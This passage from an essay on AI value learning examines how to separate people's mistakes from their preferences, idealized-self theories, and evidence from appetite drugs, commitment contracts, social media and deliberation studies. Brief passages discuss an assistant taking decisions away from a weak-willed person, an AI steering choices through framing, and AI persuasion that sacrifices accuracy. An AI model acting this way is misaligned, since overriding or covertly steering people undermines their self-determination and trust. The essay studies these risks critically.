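which is better than staying at home for 0. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth

−16 + 30/2 = −1,

so they go home. Skalse and Abate prove that the behaviour of people who discount like this generally doesn't reveal enough about their reward to determine the best policy, even for a learner that knows how they discount. They also point out that "best" has no single meaning here. To call going home a mistake is to side with the person who joined against the person now standing in the gym. Someone could also learn from the experience and stop joining gyms, but *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier methods for learning how people fall short assume that their behaviour follows a fixed policy.

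Neuroscience might distinguish between explanations that fit the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and judge from her cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and judge from his confident manner that she will lose. A printout of her reasoning would show which explanation is right if we knew what its terms referred to, but working that out for a brain is a hard problem. Even if scientists solved it, they would still have to decide which brain process represents what Ruth wants. A scan might show strong "wanting" for the cake and little "liking". Calling the cake a mistake on that basis assumes that enjoyment is what counts, which Robson and Samuelson doubt. Scientists also can't simply treat Ruth's slow, deliberate thinking as the real Ruth. Infante and colleagues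 argue that this kind of thinking evolved later than fast, automatic responses, largely to support them, so it may not have a complete set of preferences of its own.

Dearnaley hopes that a learner could use evolutionary theory to predict which errors people will make. One version assumes that people's biases were good ways of using limited brainpower in ancestral surroundings, and infers the planner from that. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this would be extremely difficult in practice and wrongly assumes that people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's. A designer can avoid the second problem by using evolution only to predict when a cue, such as the sight of cake, will have a strong pull. But Ruth's sweet tooth has the same evolutionary history whether she is weak-willed or happy with her cake, so this history can't show whether the pull belongs to her planner or her reward.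 The designer would have to add a rule that strong inherited responses to cues count as errors, but that rule would also count it as an error when parents get up at night because their baby is crying.

Language models may already have learned many of the shared assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann think people use to judge one another. Their training text includes many descriptions of lapses, regrets and excuses, so a language model would probably reject the idea that Ruth wants to be ill. That would make it much more useful in practice than a learner that knew only what she does. It is less likely to settle whether she is weak-willed or content, because the people who wrote the text disagree about such cases. One study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. A designer who relies on a language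 model to decide such cases assumes that the judgments most common in its training text, or those that its developers reinforced, are the right ones.

An assistant that had found the right pair would also have a reason to interfere. If it knew that Ruth wanted to be healthy and that her willpower failed at night, it could get her more of what she wanted by taking the decision away from her. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this holds in general for an AI that maximises the reward of an imperfectly rational person, and they concede that their framework doesn't yet capture self-determination. The designer would have to include Ruth's wish to run her own life in the reward, and the fact that she eats cake every night doesn't show how strong that wish is.

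## Does reflection lead to a stable answer?

If an AI could tell Ruth's mistakes from her preferences, it could work out what she would want without the mistakes, provided her reflection led to one answer. But she might end up wanting different things depending on what she learned first, or on how vividly she imagined it. "What Ruth would want on reflection" would then describe several targets, and somebody would have to choose among them.

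### One judge for every life

Many idealizations give the ideal self full information, including what it would be like to live each of the lives open to the person. Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that this is unworkable. He thinks that some lives can be judged only by living them, and that living one can make it impossible to experience another properly.

A woman could stay in her village and never wonder about anywhere else, or she could spend her working life in a dozen capitals. If her ideal self lived in the capitals first, it could not then experience the village as someone who had never wondered about other places. It could instead live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But remembering contentment isn't the same as being content, especially for a self that also remembers the capitals. The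 self that makes the final judgment also has its own outlook, which might distort its view of lives it experienced quite differently at the time.

Rosati doubts that such a judge could be a person. In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), she considers someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Norlin (1995), who reviewed the article, contrasts this with choosing between licorice and peach ice cream, which doesn't change your tastes. Someone who chooses obtuseness also chooses to stifle the sensibilities that would have let her appreciate the other life. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that it had no character of its own on which to base a preference. Norlin replies that Rosati never quite shows that such an adviser is impossible, only that trying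 to imagine one leads to vexing problems.

The adviser may also fail Rosati's test of authority, which requires that the actual person would care about the adviser's wishes. For example, a woman who freely points out her friends' faults may have little empathy. To understand how her bluntness affects them, her adviser has to feel it as they do, and would then want her to be kinder. But the woman may not care what her adviser wants. Norlin treats whether real people would care as an empirical question.

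Don Loeb's *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995) raises more practical doubts. As the online discussion *Against utilitarianism* summarises them, a person would need lifetimes to learn enough, and might keep changing her mind as she learned more. Brandt avoided this by using only the science of the person's own day. Loeb objects that what is good for someone would then depend implausibly on when they lived. A man who took up smoking in 1900 could easily have passed Brandt's test, but the cigarettes would have harmed him as much as they would harm a smoker today.

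The philosopher David Velleman pointed out in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988) that people can represent even a single fact in different ways, and that their desires may depend on which way they use. The man with the biscuits could learn what sugar does to teeth from a table of percentages or from a film of an extraction. Both are accurate, but the film will probably put him off biscuits more. Asking for the most vivid version doesn't solve this problem, because he could also watch a vivid film of a family eating biscuits by the fire.

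Some evidence suggests that careful thought doesn't remove effects of this kind. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2015) gave professional philosophers and other academics several versions of the trolley problem, which asks whether to sacrifice one person to save five. The order of the versions affected the philosophers' answers as much as it affected the other academics'. Making people wait, encouraging them to think about other ways of describing the case, and expertise on the issue didn't reduce the effect. The participants reflected for only minutes, so the study can't show where years of inquiry would lead. But it makes it harder to assume that order stops mattering once people are thoughtful and well informed.

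### Too many ideal selves

Horne (2022) argues in *Too many cooks* that even if full information is possible, each person would have many ideal selves who disagree. At first, correcting mistakes reduces a person's options. Someone who wants to be a famous athlete may change their mind after learning how much training and public scrutiny that life involves. But information also adds options. Someone who has never heard of kiwi fruit might love it, and the same is true of careers, places and causes.

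Horne imagines someone called Greenie, who wants health, friendship and an interesting life, and cares intensely about the environment. She could become a marine biologist, a climate scientist or an investor in green technology. She could also become an eco-terrorist, and find purpose, close friends and intellectual stimulation in planning attacks on power stations. Each life would fit her present desires, so a fully informed and consistent Greenie could choose any of them. A Greenie who became a conservationist would be horrified by the terrorist, who would despise her for doing so little.

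One might give priority to the ideal self that keeps the most of what Greenie now values. Horne doubts that this would identify a single self, because a designer could measure what she keeps by the number of values, their strength or how long she has held them. The rule also favors her starting point, although people idealize because the starting point contains errors. This problem is worse for evolved wants. The rule would protect a strong appetite because it is strong, and Samuelson and Swinkels's model suggests that an appetite can be strong simply because ancestors had poor information.

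Another proposal is to let the ideal selves vote. Suppose the man with the biscuits has three ideal selves, who each rank eating none, eating some at weekends and eating some every day.

| Ideal self | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares most about health | None | Weekends | Every day |
| Cares most about balance | Weekends | Every day | None |
| Hates rationing | Every day | None | Weekends |

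Two of the three prefer none to weekends, two prefer weekends to every day, and two prefer every day to none. Whatever the assistant buys, a majority would rather have something else. This is Condorcet's paradox. The Borda count, which gives 2 points for a first choice, 1 for a second and 0 for a last, doesn't settle the matter either, because each option scores 3.

The trouble comes from the self that likes the middle option least. If that self ranked weekends second, all three would judge the options on a single scale from fewer biscuits to more, and weekends would beat each alternative by two votes to one. Horne suspects that a clever enough voting rule could solve the technical problems, and that extreme selves such as the terrorist would tend to lose. His deeper objection is that people would have little reason to care about the result, because hardly anyone could work out what it would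 be and the selves who voted for the winner might have had contradictory reasons.

Horne prefers to let the actual person choose which ideal self to trust. The chosen self then acts like a trustee, deciding what is in the person's interest without having to follow their present wishes. Horne expects readers to object that this hands the decision back to the ignorant, weak-willed person whom idealization was supposed to correct. He replies that every candidate is already fully informed and consistent, so those errors are gone and no choice among the candidates is more rational than another.

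This is an attractive way to respect people's freedom, but it doesn't guarantee a stable answer. Horne concedes that it works only if there is a definite fact about which self the person would choose. The studies of philosophers suggest that the choice could depend on whom the person met first. An AI that introduced the candidates would have to choose their order and how to describe them, so it could steer the choice without lying. The person choosing also still has every evolved want that the process was supposed to examine. Greenie might feel a rush of recognition on meeting the terrorist, as Horne allows, and the landlord might feel one on meeting a well-read version of himself who still won't rent to foreigners.

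A designer could ask an idealized person, instead of the actual one, which idealization to use. But the designer would first have to choose an idealization to produce that person, and many idealizations would produce people who approve of them. For example, if a process turned the landlord into a zealot, the zealot would probably be grateful for it.

### Coherent people with terrible aims

Some people might reflect perfectly and still want something appalling, like Street's *ideally coherent eccentrics*. In a 2009 paper, she discusses a version of the Roman emperor Caligula who wants above all to make others suffer, and whose beliefs and desires are fully coherent. She also discusses Parfit's example of a man who cares about pain on every day except future Tuesdays. She accepts that such people would not be mistaken about their own reasons, but thinks this sounds less shocking once we picture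 how different they would have to be from any real human.

That reply is somewhat reassuring about Caligula, because hardly anyone wants only suffering, but much less so about the landlord. Many people are suspicious of outsiders, and that suspicion fits easily with loyalty, caution and love of home, so the landlord's views could survive reflection even if he is an ordinary person.

The capacity to reflect also evolved, perhaps more for arguing with other people than for finding out what is worth wanting. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber (2011), in *Why Do Humans Reason?*, argue that reasoning evolved mainly to produce arguments that persuade others and to judge the arguments others make. This would explain why people who think alone readily find support for what they already believe, and why they judge other people's arguments more strictly than their own. If Mercier and Sperber are right, the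 landlord who thinks for another year may end up with a better defence of his shortlist and no new doubts about it.

On their account, people should reason better in groups, where others have a motive to find flaws in their reasoning. People in groups do solve logic puzzles far more often than people working alone. But anyone who sees the solution to a logic puzzle can show the others that it is right, and Greenie's ideal selves have no comparable proof to show one another.

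### Asking less of reflection

Many of these objections concern full information, and a designer can require less. Norlin suggests that an account might require a person to know only what she is capable of knowing, and thinks that Rosati might accept this. Mark Murphy, quoted in *Against utilitarianism*, likewise says that a theory with a more modest condition might escape Rosati's and Sobel's criticisms. Under such a condition, the man with the biscuits would consider his options when calm, rested and aware of the main facts, without having to live a thousand lives and forget them.

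The modest version leaves more mistakes uncorrected, such as the 1900 smoker's. That is a serious fault in a definition of what is good for him, but it matters less for a value learner, which can treat his calm judgment as the best evidence available and revise its conclusions when doctors learn more.

*Against utilitarianism* also argues that Sobel demands too much in requiring a judge that never errs. Any moral system can get a case wrong, so the same demand would defeat all of them. Stephen Campbell, whose thesis the page describes, thinks a ranking of lives should be accurate but needn't be perfectly precise, as with people's rankings of ice cream. One reader there compares the problem to baldness, since some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not, and a good definition should allow for that. If half of a woman's informed selves would choose the village and half the capitals,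 perhaps neither life is better for her.

That seems right, and it means an AI shouldn't choose for her. But the reply is easiest to accept when all the undecided options are good. If half of the landlord's informed selves would accept foreign tenants and half would refuse them, this isn't a harmless borderline case for the applicants.

A designer could also have an AI act only where many different idealizations agree. All five accounts described earlier would let parents go on loving their daughter, and none would have an assistant poison Ruth. People whose ideal selves disagree about careers can still usually rule out many lives. But a designer can consult only the idealizations someone has thought of, and these may agree because the same few philosophers shaped them all. Waiting for agreement can also block good changes, as with the parliament of AIs.

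Keeping options open is another safeguard. The man's assistant could leave biscuits off this week's order, a choice he can reverse next week, instead of helping him lose the taste for them permanently. The woman could try living in one of the capitals for a year before selling her house. Some choices can't be undone, though, and putting one off may amount to making it. A couple who put off deciding whether to have children for long enough will become too old to have them.

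### Appetite drugs

Nobody has observed an ideal self, but millions of people now have some power to change their own wants. How they use that power is some evidence about which wants they would keep. The best example is drugs that imitate GLP-1, a hormone the gut releases after meals. Doctors first prescribed them for diabetes and now also prescribe them for obesity.

These drugs weaken the desire to eat as well as its effect on weight. Martin Friedrichsen and colleagues (2021) gave 72 adults with obesity either the drug semaglutide or a placebo for 20 weeks, then let them eat as much as they liked at a lunch. Those on semaglutide ate 35% fewer calories. They also reported less hunger and fewer cravings, and found it easier to control their eating.

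Demand has grown quickly. In polls by KFF, an American health research organisation, 6% of US adults said in May 2024 that they were taking a GLP-1 drug, and 12% said so in November 2025. Some of these people take it for diabetes, so the figures overstate how many set out to change their appetite.

Many people who start the drugs stop within a year. Patricia Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) followed 125,474 overweight or obese Americans who had started one of them. Within a year, 46.5% of those with type 2 diabetes and 64.8% of those without it had stopped. In Denmark, 52% of people without diabetes who began taking semaglutide for weight loss stopped within a year, according to results presented at a European diabetes conference in 2025.

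Many people who stopped taking the drug seem to have had reasons other than deciding against life with a smaller appetite. In Rodriguez and colleagues' data, people were less likely to stop if they had higher incomes or had lost more weight, and more likely to stop if they had stomach and bowel side effects. Of the people without diabetes who stopped, 36.3% started again within a year, and those who had regained weight were more likely to restart. Many of those who stopped therefore still seem to have wanted what the drug did. For the majority who hadn't restarted, the records don't show who missed their old appetite and who couldn't pay.

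The old appetite returns when people stop taking semaglutide. John Wilding and colleagues (2022) followed 327 people for a year after they stopped taking the drug and lost the diet and exercise support that came with it. They regained two-thirds of the weight they had lost. The drug is therefore a fairly safe way to experiment with one's own wants, since a person who dislikes the result can usually get their earlier wants back by stopping. Someone who endorses the change has to keep choosing to take the drug and keep paying for it.

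People who take a drug to reduce their hunger still eat, so taking it doesn't show that they regard hunger as a mistake. Some may be responding more to how others treat fat people than to any wish of their own, and might have left their appetites alone in a society that didn't mind their weight. Neither a prescription nor a lower weight shows whether people would want to have the craving, which is Lewis's test.

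### Contracts with oneself

A cheaper method is to have people lose money if they give in. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010), Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account whose balance they would lose unless a urine test six months later showed no nicotine. Only 11% signed up, but smokers who were offered the account were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than smokers who weren't. The difference persisted in a surprise test at twelve months.

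The low uptake could mean that most smokers were happy to smoke, or equally that they wanted to stop but expected to fail, so that signing would only cost them money. Such fears can be reasonable. Anett John's *When Commitment Fails* (2020) studied a savings plan, also in the Philippines, in which people chose their own penalty for missing payments. Of those who joined, 55% defaulted, most likely because they had chosen penalties too small to keep them to the plan.

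Signing up for a commitment contract is also weak evidence of what a person wants on reflection. In *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2022), Mariana Carrera and colleagues offered 1,248 gym members contracts that penalised them for going too rarely. Many accepted, and they exercised more as a result. But about half of those who accepted also took a contract that penalised them for going too often, and hardly anyone can have wanted both. Some people may have been confused, or may have agreed because someone had asked them. An assistant that treated every such agreement as what the person wants on reflection would often be wrong.

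### Screens, and what other people are doing

In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song studied phone use among about 2,000 Americans. They gave some of them an app for setting daily limits on their own future use. This group had no financial incentive to set limits, but cut its use of social media and similar apps by 16%, or 22 minutes a day, over twelve weeks. The researchers paid another group to use the apps less for three weeks, and that group kept using them less after the payments stopped. Using a model that combined these results, the researchers estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

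The estimate assumes that the self who sets the limit has the correct preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann say a learner can't do without this kind of assumption. Even so, the estimate leaves more than two-thirds of the use in place, and people who could limit their phone use mostly made small cuts.

In an earlier experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and two colleagues tested whether people stand by a larger change. They paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 US elections (*The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, 2020). These users became slightly happier, by 0.09 standard deviations, and about 80% said afterwards that the break had been good for them. After the four weeks, they used Facebook 23% less than the people who had stayed on. Most did return, though, so they approved of the break but didn't want it to be permanent.

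In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) studied whether students would prefer to leave a social media platform together, which no student can arrange alone. They offered more than 1,000 American college students money to leave a platform for four weeks. With everyone else still using it, students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok and $47 to give up Instagram. When the researchers instead proposed that other students at the university would leave too, the average student was willing to pay for this, $28 for TikTok and $10 for Instagram. The researchers estimated that 64% of active TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users would be better off if the platform didn't exist.

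These students may not be making a mistake. Each has good reason to stay on TikTok while their friends are there, so a fully informed adviser who considered each student separately would tell them all to keep the app. If they stay partly because they fear being left out, which would make sense in a species that lived in small groups, reflection might not weaken that fear. An AI that idealized each person's preferences separately would miss what most TikTok users in the study preferred. It would have to ask what they want for the group. Even then, results from four weeks at a university can't show whether they would still be glad after a year without TikTok.

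### Children

The desire for children shows the opposite pattern, because people more often regret acting on it too little. In 2025 the United Nations Population Fund reported a survey of more than 14,000 adults in 14 countries. Of those over 50, 31% said they had had fewer children than they wanted. Money was the most common reason people gave for having fewer than they wished, at 39%. Éva Beaujouan and Caroline Berghammer (2019) compared how many children women in Europe and the United States intended to have when young with how many they later had. On average, the women had fewer children than they had intended, and more of them had none than had intended to.

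These gaps don't show what the same people would want with full information. A woman who wants three children at 22 may want one at 35 because she has learned something, or only because she has run out of money. Surveys that ask about the "ideal" family also pick up views about families in general. But the results are evidence against the idea that people have small families simply because they want them, or because they reject parenthood.

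Parents rarely say they wish they had stayed childless. When Gallup asked American parents aged 45 and over in 2013 how many children they would have if they could start again, 7% said none. The true figure may be higher, because such a wish is hard to admit. Parents also answer after years of loving particular children, and that love changed what they want. Someone who never had children might be just as content with a childless life. This is an everyday case of Sobel's problem, since nobody can live both lives and compare them.

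Sterilization is a rare case in which people make a permanent decision about an evolved function. Susan Hillis and colleagues (1999) followed 11,232 American women who had been sterilized. Most stood by the choice, but an estimated 20.3% of those who had been 30 or younger at the time expressed regret within 14 years, compared with 5.9% of those who had been older. An assistant that helps people make permanent changes therefore has good reason to be more cautious with younger people.

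### Which wants people try to lose

In these studies, people mostly try to weaken desires that companies can easily trigger and that undermine people's own long-term plans, such as desires for food, nicotine and phone use. They usually try to reduce these desires and seldom to eliminate them. People who reject a desire's evolved function often keep the desire itself, as when someone chooses sterilization but continues to have sex. This fits the view that people judge desires by how they affect the life they are trying to lead, and pay little attention to whether the desires still serve their evolved function.

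The pattern may depend a good deal on which drugs people can buy. Drug companies have worked for decades on drugs that reduce appetite because so many people will pay for them. Nobody can buy a drug that weakens parental love or makes landlords trust strangers, so we can't tell from people's behaviour who would take one.

The closest evidence on group feeling comes from attempts to change it. Calvin Lai and colleagues (2016) tested, with more than 6,000 students, nine brief exercises meant to reduce automatic preferences for white over black people. All nine reduced the preference immediately, but none still had an effect several hours to several days later. Short exercises may be too weak to produce lasting change. The students also hadn't set out to lose the preference, so the study can't show whether people would endorse the change if it lasted.

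### When people reflect together

If reflection tends toward one answer, people who deliberate together should come to agree more. James Fishkin and colleagues (2021) tested this by bringing together more than 500 American voters for a long weekend in 2019. The voters read balanced briefings, questioned experts and discussed five major issues in mixed groups. Compared with a similar group that stayed at home, Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the most divisive proposals and came to dislike each other less.

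David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie (2007) found the opposite in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* Residents of liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs met in separate groups to discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. People within each group came to agree more, but the liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative, so the two cities moved further apart.

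The meetings differed in length, in the information people received, and in who attended, so comparing them can't show which difference caused the different outcomes. Still, they show that discussion can lead people to agree on different answers. Whoever decides whether the landlord's applicants may join a residents' meeting could therefore also be deciding which answer its participants reach.

Discussion can help even when people still disagree afterward. Christian List and colleagues (2013) analysed a series of these events and found that participants often came closer to ranking the options along a single shared scale, especially on issues that had received little public attention. The same change would have settled the vote among the biscuit eater's ideal selves. People who share such a scale can usually find a compromise that beats every alternative, even if nobody's values change.

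Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation*, built an AI system that mediates small-group discussions. It reads the members' opinions, drafts a statement for them to endorse, and revises it after they criticise it. In studies with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. But the system writes statements it predicts the group will endorse, and people can endorse the same statement for different reasons. A short discussion of public policy is also weak evidence about whether their deeper values would converge.

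An AI can also produce agreement by being persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom talked with AI models about political issues. The models changed people's minds most when they filled their answers with factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. If every landlord talked through his doubts with the same assistant and they all came to agree, the cause might be good reasons or only the assistant's influence. A designer could learn more by giving similar landlords assistants that start from opposing positions and checking whether the landlords still reach the same view.
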